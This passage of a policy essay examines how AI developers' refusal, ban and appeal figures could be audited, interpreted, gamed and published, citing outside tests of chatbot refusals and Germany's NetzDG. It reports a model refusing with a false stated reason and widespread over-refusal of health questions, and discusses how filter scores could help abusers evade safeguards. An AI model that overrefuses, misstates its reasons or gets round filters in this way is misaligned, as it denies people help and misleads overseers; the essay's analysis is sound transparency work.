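An auditor with access to the developer's systems can compare the log with records that the developer keeps for other purposes. Billing records are useful because a developer that failed to record paid requests would lose money. If they show 1,000,000 API requests and the log has only 985,000 attempts, the auditor can ask about the other 15,000. But Anthropic doesn't charge for some of the requests it blocks, so billing records would be better for finding missing answers than missing refusals. Records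 from the servers that first receive each request would include both answered and refused requests.

The auditor should also read a random sample of conversations and compare them with their log entries, which is the most direct way to find refusals labelled as errors. The sample has to come from the servers, because a sample drawn from the log would exclude any conversation missing from it. The auditor can also inspect the code to confirm that the system writes the ATTEMPT before any filter runs, and to look for safeguards that weaken answers without creating an entry.

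Ofcom's investigation of X over the Grok images gives some idea of what this access can add. Companies must answer Ofcom's requests for information accurately and completely or face fines. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that the evidence revealed a flaw in X's age checks, which let accounts that had not proved their age see pornography, though only under specific conditions. The flaw was not directly related to the reports about Grok, and X fixed it after Ofcom raised it.

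The same case shows how the scope of an investigation can limit what it finds. In February 2026 Ofcom determined that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in the investigation, even though xAI makes Grok (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). An auditor whose contract covered a developer's chat app but not its API would likewise miss what happened through the API.

Kamimura also mentions special hardware that can prove which program a computer is running. An auditor could use it to confirm that a particular server runs the version of the software that logs every request. It would not prove that the developer has no other servers.

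A log cannot prove that it is complete. An auditor can make a large omission difficult, because the developer would have to falsify its billing and server records consistently, but both the auditor and the testers could overlook a few hundred missing requests in 100 million. A log also cannot prove that a decision was right. If a chatbot refused to tell a nurse how much of a painkiller is fatal, the entry could be genuine, unaltered and correctly labelled, and the refusal could still be a mistake.

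## What outsiders can infer from the figures

Even when a total is complete, accurate and honestly labelled, readers may not be able to tell from it whether a developer's safeguards work well, because very different situations can produce the same number.

### Refusal totals

Every refusal is either a forbidden request that the system caught or an acceptable one that it turned down by mistake. If "harmful" means forbidden by the developer's policy, the total is:

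refusals = requests × [harmful share × catch rate + harmless share × false-refusal rate]

The catch rate is the share of harmful requests that a system refuses, and the false-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Two hypothetical services each receive a million requests and have a catch rate of 90%. The first is under attack, with 1% of its requests harmful, and has a false-refusal rate of 1%. The second is over-strict, with 0.1% of its requests harmful and a false-refusal rate of 1.8%.

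| | Service under attack | Over-strict service |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests received | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful requests refused | 9,000 | 900 |
| Harmless requests refused | 9,900 | 17,982 |
| Total refusals | 18,900 | 18,882 |
| Share of refusals that were mistakes | 52% | 95% |

Both would report about 18,900 refusals, although almost every refusal at the over-strict service was a mistake.

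Changes over time are just as ambiguous. If refusals at the service under attack rose to 27,800, harmful requests might have doubled, or the false-refusal rate might have risen from 1% to 1.9% while the number of harmful requests stayed the same.

The total does set an upper limit on false refusals. The service can't have refused more than 18,900 harmless requests, so if at least nine in ten requests are harmless, its false-refusal rate is no higher than 2.1%. Outsiders could use this to refute a claim that the chatbot refuses a tenth of all requests, but not to tell whether its false-refusal rate is 1% or 1.8%.

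Reviewers could estimate the missing values by reading a random sample of refused requests and another of answered requests. If 48% of the refused sample were harmful, the service under attack caught about 9,000 harmful requests. If 0.1% of the answered sample were harmful, it missed about 1,000. It would then have received about 10,000 harmful requests and caught about 90% of them. With a sample of only 10,000 answered requests, ten of them harmful, the catch rate could be from about 83% to 95%.

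### Anthropic's appeals

Anthropic's half-yearly totals of bans, appeals and overturned bans allow a few simple calculations.

| Period | Appeals as a share of bans | Share of appeals that succeeded | Overturned bans as a share of all bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

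Neither 10.6% nor 0.37% is Anthropic's error rate for early 2026. The 10.6% covers only decisions that users appealed, as do the reversal rates of social media platforms. The 0.37% treats the roughly 11 million bans that nobody appealed as correct. If a student lost an account by mistake and moved to another chatbot instead of appealing, that ban would count as correct.

Both figures also omit any mistakes that Anthropic found without an appeal. Meta's *Restored content* (2022) describes a measure that includes posts the company restored without an appeal. Anthropic publishes only successful appeals, so if it had found a faulty filter and reopened 100,000 accounts at once, those accounts might not appear in its figures.

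The figures can still give a rough range for early 2026. If the 42,000 overturned bans were the only mistakes, Anthropic wrongly banned 42,000 accounts. If bans that nobody appealed were mistaken as often as those that people did appeal, the total would be 10.6% of 11.4 million, or about 1.2 million. The top of the range is nearly thirty times the bottom, and even this range depends on several assumptions:

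- **Anthropic's reviewers decided the appeals correctly.** If they rejected some valid appeals, both ends of the range are too low. If they reopened some accounts out of leniency, both are too high.
- **The appeals concern bans from the same six months.** Anthropic doesn't say when it made the bans that people appealed. If some of the 42,000 dated from 2025, the minimum for early 2026 would be lower. People banned in late June may also have appealed in July.
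- **Anthropic had decided all the appeals it counted.** If 100,000 of the 398,000 were still waiting, the success rate among decided appeals would be 14.1%, and the top of the range would rise to 1.6 million.
- **Anthropic was no more likely to be wrong about people who did not appeal.** This is plausible, but a scammer with thousands of fake accounts could appeal against every ban automatically, while an innocent user might not know that appeals exist. With enough of both, the true number could exceed 1.2 million.

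The jump in the success rate of appeals from 3.3% to 10.6% could reflect a sharp fall in the accuracy of bans or a change in the kinds of ban that people appeal. For example, 3% of appeals against hacking bans might succeed, compared with 12% of appeals against bans for using Claude in an unsupported country, where a user might be able to prove their location. If the location cases grew from 3% of appeals to 84%, the overall rate would rise from 3.3% to 10.6% even if both kinds of ban stayed as accurate as before.

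A single technical fault at Anthropic could also produce a burst of successful appeals in an otherwise ordinary half-year. Meta reported that a bug more than doubled its wrongful removals for a very brief period in late 2025.

Comparing Anthropic's 10.6% with the 30% that the European Commission reports for platforms in the EU doesn't help much, for the same reasons that reversal rates are hard to compare between platforms.

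### Re-reviewing a random sample

The most direct way to estimate how many bans are wrongful is to re-examine a random sample of them, whether or not anyone appealed. Meta uses this method for its precision figures on removed posts. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that reviewers label a sample of the content the company acted against, sometimes with two people reviewing each item and a third settling disagreements.

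Suppose Anthropic drew 1,000 of its 11.4 million bans at random and reviewers found 50 of them, or 5%, to be wrong. The usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000) ≈ 0.014

The true rate would probably lie within about 1.4 percentage points of 5%, or roughly 410,000 to 730,000 wrongful bans. This range is far narrower than 42,000 to 1.2 million and doesn't depend on guesses about who appeals. The margin depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the number of bans, so 1,000 reviews would have given about the same margin when Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in a half-year. Halving the margin would take 4,000 reviews.

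The reviewers should work blind, because if they know that a colleague has already banned the account, they may look for reasons to agree. Anthropic could hide the original decisions, mix in accounts it had investigated and cleared, and ask the reviewers what they would have done.

Anthropic would also need to sample bans separately for each reason. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that an overall accuracy figure mostly describes spam, because Facebook acts against hundreds of millions of pieces of spam each quarter but fewer than 10 million pieces of content that involve violence and incitement. Meta instead measures the error rate for each kind of harm, multiplies it by the number of removals of that kind and adds up the results.

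The same arithmetic could matter a great deal for AI bans. In an invented breakdown of the 11.4 million bans, 10.8 million are for fake accounts, with an error rate of 4%, and 600,000 are for hacking, with an error rate of 20%. The overall error rate is 4.8%. A reader who applied that rate to the hacking bans would estimate about 29,000 wrongful bans instead of 120,000.

A single random sample of 1,000 would also contain only about 50 hacking bans. If five of those were wrong, the true error rate could be anywhere from 4% to 21%. When Meta has too few samples for a category, it uses the accuracy rate of the next broader category, which could hide a high error rate in the smaller one.

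Repeated samples can show a trend. Meta's precision on Instagram rose from more than 87% in the third quarter of 2025 to the around 92% mentioned earlier. If Meta's method stayed the same, the rise is much better evidence of improvement than a drop in appeals would be.

Even careful re-review has limits. Reviewers make mistakes, and the company picks and pays them unless someone else runs the exercise. They may also have little evidence, since a ban for running fake accounts may depend on payment details and login patterns rather than anything the user typed. And they would be testing only whether a ban followed Anthropic's rules, so they would have to mark a ban as correct if someone had used Claude while travelling in an unsupported country, even if that person had done no harm.

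### Comparisons between developers

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent about 8.4 times as many child-safety reports as Anthropic. The published user figures are too vague to calculate reports per user, which seems like a fairer comparison.

Search Engine Journal reports that ChatGPT's search feature had about 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU in the six months to March 2026. Anthropic says only that its own EU figure was "well below" 45 million in the six months to October 2025. If Claude had 19 million EU users, the two companies would have made about the same number of reports per user. With 30 million, OpenAI would have made about 60% more per user than Anthropic, and with 10 million, Anthropic would have made nearly twice as many per user as OpenAI. These comparisons are crude because they divide worldwide reports by European users, and the periods don't match.

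A correct rate per user would still reflect differences in the companies' products and definitions, and fake accounts can distort ban totals even more. Suppose a criminal tries to register 10,000 accounts with each of two developers. One developer requires a working phone number and blocks all 10,000 at sign-up, so it has nobody to ban. The other lets them in, closes them an hour later and reports 10,000 bans. The second developer looks stricter, although its defences were slightly worse. Its overturn rate may also look better, because criminals who can easily open new accounts have little reason to appeal, so their bans raise the total without adding to the number overturned.

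### The same questions for every model

Outsiders can avoid some of these problems by writing the requests themselves. If researchers send the same prompts to every model, differences in refusals can't be due to the models having different users.

SpeechMap, a volunteer project, asks models to compose contentious speech and publishes the results. It has collected about 569,000 responses from 269 models. Compliance can vary a lot even within one product. Grok 4.20 fully complied with 98.2% of requests when it reasoned before answering and 62.6% when it didn't.

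SpeechMap's work has also led to at least one change. After it published a poor result for Grok 4 Fast, someone from xAI asked for a retest. SpeechMap reports that xAI had edited the model's standing instructions to reduce refusals, and that compliance rose from 77.5% to 94.1% with reasoning and from 77.9% to 97.9% without it. xAI didn't have to publish any records for this to happen. But SpeechMap measures only whether a model writes what it is asked to, so its scores can't show whether any of the extra answers were harmful.

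Rankings from such tests depend heavily on the questions and the scoring. An early SpeechMap leaderboard of 19 developers ranked Mistral second, OpenAI sixteenth and Anthropic eighteenth. A 2025 comparison of eight models by The Future of Free Speech, a free-expression think tank, ranked OpenAI's GPT-5 second, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 third and Mistral's model sixth. The think tank still found Mistral among the developers most willing to generate controversial content, so the rankings may differ partly because it also reviewed companies' terms and transparency reports.

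A developer's score can also change when a different model labels the responses. When SpeechMap replaced GPT-4o with Grok 4.1 Fast as the judge, the share of full compliance across all models barely changed, at about 64%, but Anthropic's score fell from 42.9 to 39.3 and Alibaba overtook it. Outsiders can therefore infer very little from a gap of a few points between two developers.

Matched requests are more informative than rankings. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, asked ten models for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places (*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, 2026). Five of the places, including China and Thailand, enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The models refused 34% of requests about those five and 14% about the others, even though the researchers sent every request from Australia, where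 none of these laws apply.

The average hides large differences between models. Llama 4 Maverick refused 30% of requests about the restrictive places and none about the others, while GPT-5.2 refused 24% and 23% respectively. The Board's figures also appear to contain an error, because Gemini 3 Flash has no refusals in the text but a 25% refusal rate in the table on Taiwan. The figures would match if the table had swapped the labels of the Google and DeepSeek models.

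In the same test, models gave reasons for refusing that could not be true. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the Board calls Claude Sonnet 4, refused to make a flyer against Turkey's president because, it said, it didn't target world leaders: "This applies to any political figure, regardless of country." It then produced all five flyers requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. In a refusal log, "policy on political figures" would have looked like a good reason for the Turkish refusals, and only the responses to the matching requests showed that it was false.

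Repeating a test can reveal changes that a company hasn't announced. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* reports results from a text-repetition test run every two weeks on Wikipedia articles. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on one group of articles about Israel rose from 20% to 60%. GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion then rose from 0% to 20%.

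The abortion figure came from only two articles. To check whether it was due to chance, the researchers sent four articles to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. It refused to repeat "History of abortion" every time and never refused a control article on skilled workers. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had repeated that article before, so a single run could have recorded either result. The researchers concluded that refusals on abortion had probably increased, but they could only speculate about the cause. One possibility was a Texas bill on abortion pills that was in the news that week.

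Most tests give the system no information about the user, which can hide differences in how it responds to different users. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 conversations with six systems in which a scripted user revealed a randomly chosen political identity before asking for an opinion. On abortion, Claude took a position 35% of the time for strongly conservative users and almost never for others, while Google's Gemma never took one. Timoneda used a broad definition of refusal that included any answer without a position. But because the scripts were otherwise identical, the users' apparent politics must have caused the difference in Claude's answers.

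The language of a question can matter even more. Timoneda cites an earlier finding by Urman and Makhortykh that Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin asked in Russian and 19% of those asked in English. An English-only audit, like the Oversight Board's, would miss this difference.

### Health questions

The results of tests with health questions can depend heavily on whether researchers use a chatbot's app or its API. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested five chatbots with 30 questions about suicide, asking each question 100 times through the ordinary app and 100 times through the API. The chatbots gave direct answers 62.2% of the time in the apps and 77.4% through the APIs. For the questions that clinicians rated most dangerous, the figures were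 4.6% and 24.8%. Claude gave a direct answer to one of these questions, about firearms, every time through the API and never in the app.

The Oversight Board used APIs with the cloud providers' extra filters switched off. That was a sensible way to study the underlying models, but the resulting refusal percentages don't describe what people see in an app. Readers can't correct for this by simply adjusting the percentages upwards, because Gemini answered Cantor and colleagues' questions slightly more often in its app than through its API.

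A direct answer isn't always more dangerous than a refusal. When a user said they were having suicidal thoughts and asked for advice, Grok gave a direct answer all 100 times through the API and never in its app. The app may have pointed some users to outside help, but refusing to engage with someone in that position can do harm. A developer could report the app's 100 responses as successful safety interventions.

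In the four days after Claude Fable 5 launched, Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues entered 500 ordinary health questions into the app by hand (*Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*, 2026). The safety filter sent 243 of them (48.6%) to the weaker Opus 4.8. In another 21 cases, a safety interruption cut Fable off after it had begun to answer, which could leave a patient with half an explanation.

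The filter apparently reacted to medical vocabulary. It switched models for 32 of 36 questions about cancer but only one of 55 about diagnosis or treatment, which people tend to phrase in everyday words. It flagged "Can low blood pressure cause blue lips?" but not the same question about high blood pressure. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 19% of the 500 questions, mostly not the ones the filter flagged, so one company's model may answer a question that another company's safeguards block.

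Outsiders have good reasons not to treat 48.6% as a rate of false refusals. The researchers did not record whether Opus then answered, and it may well have answered adequately. Nobody independently checked that every question was harmless. The 500 questions were also the first alphabetically in a longer list, although adjusting for the mix of topics or question types gave nearly the same result. Anthropic changed the safeguards when it brought the model back on 1 July, so the figure describes only the version from the first few days.

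### Evidence that only a log could add

Anthropic had said that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, about a tenth of the rate in this test. Both figures can be right, because Anthropic's covers sessions on every subject. Cantor and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 5% of ChatGPT messages concern health. If about 5% of Claude sessions also concerned health, and each of those contained one question like those in the test, switches on health questions would affect about 2.4% of all sessions. That is below Anthropic's 5%, but the share of Claude sessions that concern health is a guess.

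The developer's records could replace the guess with a number. Counts of model switches and conversations by subject would show how many of the people who asked Claude about cancer got Opus instead. Outsiders' tests can't show this. Cantor and colleagues, for instance, weighted a question about where to buy thick rope the same as a plea for help from someone with suicidal thoughts.

Researchers can combine the two kinds of evidence. *Beyond Simulations* put the same 30 questions about suicide to Ash, a mental health chatbot, and examined 20,000 real conversations. The fixed questions allow comparison with other models, while the conversations include things people say to Ash that researchers might not have thought to ask.

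Records could also help to explain changes in refusals. Outsiders can sometimes guess which mechanism produced a refusal. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) separates error messages and stock replies, which probably come from filters, from refusals that the model itself writes. But outsiders who saw refusals on abortion rise in September 2025 could not tell whether OpenAI had changed a policy, updated a filter or done neither. A log of the policy and filter versions in force for each refusal could have shown at least part of the cause.

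Researchers could test account actions by breaking the rules on purpose and seeing how long their accounts stay open, but that would reveal little about how often a company bans innocent people. Mistaken referrals to the police would be even harder to study, since researchers would have to write convincing threats and risk a visit from the police.

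## How developers and abusers may adapt to publication

A developer has little reason to distort its refusal count while only its own staff see it. It gains a reason once customers, journalists and regulators judge it by the count, because changing the count is often easier than improving the service. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when authorities rely on them for control.

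People can also change their behaviour to improve a published figure. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates after heart bypass surgery. In a 2003 study, the economists Dranove, Kessler, McClellan and Satterthwaite compared elderly heart patients in the two states with those elsewhere, before and after publication. They found that surgeons had shifted towards healthier patients and that results got worse for sicker ones. The states had adjusted the rates for how ill patients were, but doctors could see risks that the adjustment missed. An AI developer judged on its harmful medical answers could similarly stop answering difficult medical questions.

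### Ways to improve a figure

The easiest way for a developer to lower its published counts is to narrow a definition, perhaps by counting only filter blocks as refusals. A developer can also keep the definition and make the counted event rarer, for example by placing the appeals form behind three menus. Fewer users would then appeal, so fewer bans would be overturned.

A developer embarrassed by how many health questions it had blocked could file some of them under "other violations". Platforms already heavily use the catch-all category in the EU's database, and X has labelled nearly all its entries there as synthetic media.

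Replacing refusals with weak answers is harder to notice. Suppose a chatbot refuses 3% of requests, and its developer retrains it to refuse 1% and answer the other 2% with generalities. Users get no more help than before. Some may be worse off, as with silent downgrades, because after a plain refusal they would at least have known to look elsewhere.

A company may want a published figure to rise or fall, depending on the criticism it faces. If one of its users commits a violent attack, it may want to look strict, and it could easily close a million dormant spam accounts. A company accused of censorship may instead want to look open, so it could make its filters less sensitive or edit its model's instructions, as xAI did after Grok 4 Fast's poor SpeechMap result.

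A company can also publish only the cases that flatter it, a risk with threat reports, or drop a statistic when it gets worse.

Developers can use any of these methods without publishing a false number, and they may have good motives for some of the changes. A model that offers a safer alternative may be better than one that refuses flatly, and a company may rename a category because the old name confused people. The published figures would look the same whatever the motive.

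### Facebook's complaint form in Germany

AI developers don't yet publish regular refusal counts, so there is no record of how they would respond to the pressure of publishing them. A German social media law provides a well-documented example of how a company's choices can affect the number it reports.

The Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) took full effect on 1 January 2018. Social networks with at least two million registered users in Germany had to remove "manifestly unlawful" posts within 24 hours of a complaint. The law covered 22 existing offences, including insult and incitement to hatred. Networks that received more than 100 complaints a year also had to publish figures on those complaints every six months.

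Heldt (2019), in *Reading between the lines and the numbers*, compared the first reports, which covered January to June 2018.

| Network | Reported total | Where users could complain under the law |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 264,818 | In the ordinary tool for reporting a post |
| YouTube | 214,827 | In the ordinary tool for reporting a video or comment |
| Facebook | 886 | On a separate form, away from the post |

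Facebook had the most users of the three, but someone who clicked to report a post there saw only categories from the company's own rules, such as nudity or harassment. To complain under the law, they had to find a link to a separate form near the company's legal notice. According to Facebook's *NetzDG Transparency Report July 2018* (2018), the form asked them to identify the sections of the criminal code the post had broken, explain why it was unlawful, and sign electronically. Heldt notes that the form also warned users that a false statement could be punishable.

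The three totals do not all use the same unit. *Praktischer Regulierungseffekt des Netzwerkdurchsetzungsgesetzes* (2021), the German federal government's answer to members of parliament, explains that YouTube's figure counts reported items. Facebook's 886 complaints covered 1,704 items, so YouTube's total was still 126 times as high as Facebook's when both are counted in items.

Heldt thought the design suggested that Facebook was pushing users away from the form, although the law did not require networks to build the form into their existing tools. In *Regulating transparency?*, Wagner, Rozgonyi and colleagues (2020) also examined how Facebook and Twitter had implemented the law, and discussed "dark patterns", design techniques that manipulate users. This does not prove that Facebook wanted a small number for its report, because it may simply have wanted fewer complaints with a 24-hour deadline.

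On 2 July 2019 Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million over the company's report on complaints it had received. The office's president told parliament the following year that the report covered only a small part of those complaints, because Facebook counted only those made on a "relatively hidden" form that was hard to use (Friehe (2020), in *Schriftliche Stellungnahme für die öffentliche Anhörung am 17. Juni 2020*). The office also objected to what the report said about staff training and feedback to users.

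Part of the evidence came from Facebook's own reports. Drabiniok (2019), in *Federal Office for Justice fines Facebook*, explains that the office noticed discrepancies between Facebook's NetzDG report and its separate report on enforcing its own rules. Many users had reported unlawful posts with the ordinary button, and Facebook had left those complaints out of the NetzDG report.

Facebook said the law was unclear, as DW's *Germany fines Facebook over hate speech complaints* (2019) reported, and formally objected to the fine. The case was still pending in October 2021, according to Peukert's *Das Netzwerkdurchsetzungsgesetz* (2022).

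Facebook's reported total stayed low for another year and a half after the fine and then jumped.

| Period | Complaints to Facebook under the law |
|---|---|
| January–June 2018 | 886 |
| July–December 2018 | 500 |
| January–June 2019 | 674 |
| July–December 2019 | 3,087 |
| January–June 2020 | 4,292 |
| July–December 2020 | 4,211 |
| January–June 2021 | 77,671 |

Facebook's *NetzDG Transparency Report July 2021* (2021) gives the likely reason for the last figure. In late 2020 the company began putting a link to the form next to each post, and by the first half of 2021 everyone in Germany had the link. The new form accepted only one post at a time, which would raise the number of complaints even if people reported the same posts as before. But the number of reported items also rose about fifteenfold, from 4,401 to 67,028, and unlawful posts are very unlikely to have multiplied that quickly.

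It is less clear why Facebook moved the link. The fine may have contributed, and so may a bill that would require networks to put the complaint route next to the content. Friehe credited his office's proceedings with persuading several networks to make substantial improvements. He also reported that networks often changed their complaint routes and usually changed them back after a few days or weeks, so his staff had to keep checking the routes on several kinds of device.

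The German figures also show how cases can move from one category to another. YouTube checked each complaint against its own rules first, and against criminal law only if the item passed. The share of the resulting removals that YouTube attributed to the law fell from 27.7% in the first half of 2018 to 2.5% in the second half of 2020, even though total removals rose.

Although the removals attributed to the law might suggest that it had almost stopped working, Peukert thinks it probably helped make the networks tighten their own rules. If so, the shift reflects a real change of policy. But an AI developer that reported legally required refusals separately from refusals under its own policy could make one category shrink in the same way without answering any more requests.

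### Banks and the cost of silence

Other pressures push companies to report too much. Banks have to tell the authorities about suspicious transactions, and they risk large fines if they miss money laundering. The economist Előd Takáts modelled the resulting over-reporting mathematically in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, first published by the International Monetary Fund in 2007. In his model, a bank sees how suspicious each transaction is, and a government relies on the bank's reports to decide what to investigate.

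In simplified form, the bank files a report whenever:

probability of crime × fine for missing it > cost of filing

If a report costs $100 to file and the fine for failing to report a crime is $10,000, a bank reports transactions with more than a 1% chance of being criminal. If the fine rises to $1 million, it reports anything above 0.01%. Investigators then receive a much longer list of mostly innocent transactions and have more trouble finding the serious cases. If the bank reported every transaction, investigators would know no more about which ones to investigate than if it reported none.

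Takáts compared the model with American data. Fines had increased and banks were filing many more reports, yet prosecutions for money laundering had fallen. This fits the model but does not prove it, because he had no similar country with unchanged fines for comparison, and prosecutors may have had other priorities after the September 2001 attacks.

A 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for American banks, offers similar evidence. The 19 participating banks filed more than 640,000 reports in a year, and at the median bank, about 4% led to a follow-up from law enforcement. The 4% figure probably understates the reports' value, since investigators can search them without contacting the bank. The institute also had an interest in showing that the reporting rules were wasteful.

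For AI developers, the closest equivalent is a referral to the police. If a government fined OpenAI for every attacker it failed to report but never for a needless referral, the company would have good reason to lower its threshold for making referrals. Publishing the number of referrals could add to that pressure if the press treated a low number as a sign of negligence.

The comparison with bank reporting is weaker for refusals and bans. American banks must keep their reports secret from the customer, and the law protects banks from lawsuits over the reports. A user who is refused or banned usually notices and may move to a competitor, which gives developers some reason not to be too strict. Publication also carries no fine by itself.

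The German law is a closer test for content decisions, because networks risked fines of up to €50 million if they systematically failed to handle complaints properly. Critics feared that the networks would delete lawful posts to be safe. The Bundesregierung's *Stand des Netzwerkdurchsetzungsgesetzes und Digital Services Acts* (2022) says that an official evaluation found no sign of systematic over-removal, and that the networks rejected most complaints. It adds that a 2021 study by Liesching and others, which also covered removals under the networks' own rules, did find signs of systematic over-removal.

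YouTube removed 27% of the items reported to it in the first half of 2018, but that rate is weak evidence about over-removal because it does not show how many of the removed items were lawful. Someone would have had to review a sample of them to find out.

Takáts proposed lower fines and a small fee for each report to discourage banks from filing needless ones. A developer's published figures could also discourage needless referrals if they included the share that police found groundless.

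### What log entries could teach abusers

People who want forbidden help from a chatbot would also read the log. Its value to them depends on how much it adds to what the chatbot has already shown them.

Publishing a filter's confidence score, its estimate of how likely a request is to break a rule, would probably help abusers the most. Someone who rewords a request and is refused again learns only that the new wording failed too. If they could see that the score had dropped, they would know the change had helped.

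In a 2018 study, Ilyas, Engstrom, Athalye and Lin used software to trick an image classifier into mislabelling pictures. The software needed a median of about 11,550 attempts when it could see the classifier's scores, and about 2.7 million when it could see only the final label. Pictures can be altered in much smaller steps than sentences, so the gap for a chatbot could be very different.

A precise category could show which of several sensitive elements in a request triggered the filter. Timing can also reveal how the safeguards work. The gap between a request and a ban would suggest how long an account lasts before anyone reviews it, and a sudden burst of entries might reveal the date of a filter update. Exact times would help abusers find their own entries in the log, which they would need to do before they could learn much from a score.

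Totals are much less useful to abusers. A report of 41,200 blocked hacking requests in six months doesn't show which wording would have worked. Very small categories are an exception. If a group ran 500 accounts for some rare purpose and the developer reported investigating 12 accounts in that category, the group would know that at least 488 had escaped notice. Daily totals are risky in a similar way, because someone could send a large batch of requests on one day and see whether the count jumped.

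Defenders of secrecy can argue that detailed records would help people get past filters, and that developers would then need broader filters that block more harmless requests. Anthropic made a similar argument for its hidden safeguard in Fable 5.

One argument for publishing the reasons for refusals is that abusers already learn from each refusal they see. A determined abuser can try hundreds of wordings from several accounts, while a nurse with a question about an overdose will probably try once or twice. Hiding the reason for a refusal may therefore inconvenience the nurse more than the abuser.

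This reply works for broad reasons, such as "hacking tools", which an abuser could usually guess. It does not work for scores or for decisions the user cannot see. Users cannot learn from a refusal that staff are investigating their account, but a log entry recording a referral to the police could warn a suspect before the police act. Cryptographers can publish the design of a cipher because its security rests on a secret key. A filter has no such key and will always make some mistakes near its threshold, so publishing its exact threshold is more dangerous.

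### Making the figures harder to game

Fixed definitions make relabelling easier to detect, but they must also cover how events come to be counted. German law required Facebook to report complaints about unlawful content, but the company could still decide which button users had to press for a complaint to count. An AI developer should therefore publish the number of appeals with a description of how users reach the appeals form, and say when that route changed. If it changes a definition, it can publish figures for one period under both the old and new versions, so that readers can see how much of the difference comes from the wording.

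The German government also tried to fix the labels. It said an amendment would require networks to state whether they made each removal under their own rules or under criminal law. Readers could then see cases moving between the two categories, though networks could still rewrite their rules.

Paired measures make it harder for developers to look good by being too strict or too lenient. In a hypothetical sample of 10,000 requests, 100 are harmful and the rest are harmless.

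| Filter | Harmful requests it missed | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 40 of 100 | 50 of 9,900 |
| Strict | 10 of 100 | 500 of 9,900 |
| More accurate | 10 of 100 | 100 of 9,900 |

A developer judged only on missed harms would choose a strict filter, or a lenient one if judged only on false refusals. If it has to publish both numbers, changing the filter's threshold improves one and worsens the other, so it needs a more accurate filter to improve both.

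The developer could also cheat by keeping the strict filter and having the model give vague answers to 400 of the 500 harmless requests it would otherwise refuse. It would then report 10 missed harms and 100 false refusals, the same counts as the developer with the more accurate filter. To catch this, reviewers would have to judge whether harmless requests got useful answers, not just whether they were refused. The two counts also depend on an honest definition of harm, and they don't determine how many false refusals are worth accepting to prevent one harmful answer.

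Publishing logs after a delay reduces what abusers can learn from them, provided the filter changes in the meantime. Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards about three weeks after launch, so detailed entries from those weeks would have been much less useful to an abuser six months later. They might still have helped, because a new filter version can keep some of the old one's weaknesses.

The delay also has a downside for everyone else. If a filter wrongly blocks questions about cancer, patients need the developer to fix it now, and a report six months later may come too late to prevent harm. The developer could publish broad totals promptly and delay only the detailed entries. It could also tell affected users immediately why it refused or intervened, and publish a signed root of the log each day so that nobody could edit the entries undetected before their release.

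Coarse categories are a more awkward remedy, because the vagueness that limits what abusers can learn also lets a developer hide its mistakes. The category "biology" reveals less about a filter than a list of forbidden techniques would, but it groups a blocked question about cancer with a request for help with a weapon. A compromise is to separate subjects that ordinary users would recognise, such as medical questions and laboratory work, without listing the terms or techniques that trigger the filter.

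Developers could publish coarse categories and share scores, thresholds and exact times only with auditors, who could check the categories against the detailed records. If auditors read 500 randomly chosen entries in the "other violations" category and found that 200 were health questions, they could report that the published health figure was too low without revealing how the filter works or what any user had asked.

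## Who can require publication, and who may see the detail

Developers still decide most of what they publish about refusals and bans. Governments have begun to require some records, usually for a regulator to read, but none of the main EU, American or Australian laws clearly requires a company to publish how often its chatbot refuses.

### ChatGPT's new duties in the EU

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission added ChatGPT to the very large online search engines that face extra duties under the Digital Services Act, joining Google Search and Bing. ChatGPT's search feature had about 185.6 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September, roughly four times the 45 million threshold, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, according to the Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox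 Under Digital Services Act*. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* reports that the Commission can fine companies that break the rules up to 6% of their global revenue.

OpenAI has been reporting on its moderation once a year. The Act requires very large search engines to report at least every six months. Very large platforms must also state how accurate their automated moderation is in each official language. The paragraph that requires this doesn't mention search engines, so OpenAI can probably omit the breakdown by language, even though outside tests have found that what chatbots refuse differs greatly between languages.

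OpenAI must also pay for an independent audit each year and give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises. The auditor checks whether the company complied with the Act, which could include checking whether its published figures are complete. OpenAI then has three months to publish the audit report. It may remove confidential material from the public version but must send regulators the full report. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) points out in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* that companies choose their own auditors.

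Researchers can apply to a national regulator for access to OpenAI's internal data. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge. The research must examine either "systemic risks" in the EU (such as threats to elections, health or fundamental rights) or how well the company reduces them. A study of whether ChatGPT refuses questions about cancer might qualify, but one about wrongly banned programmers could be harder to justify.

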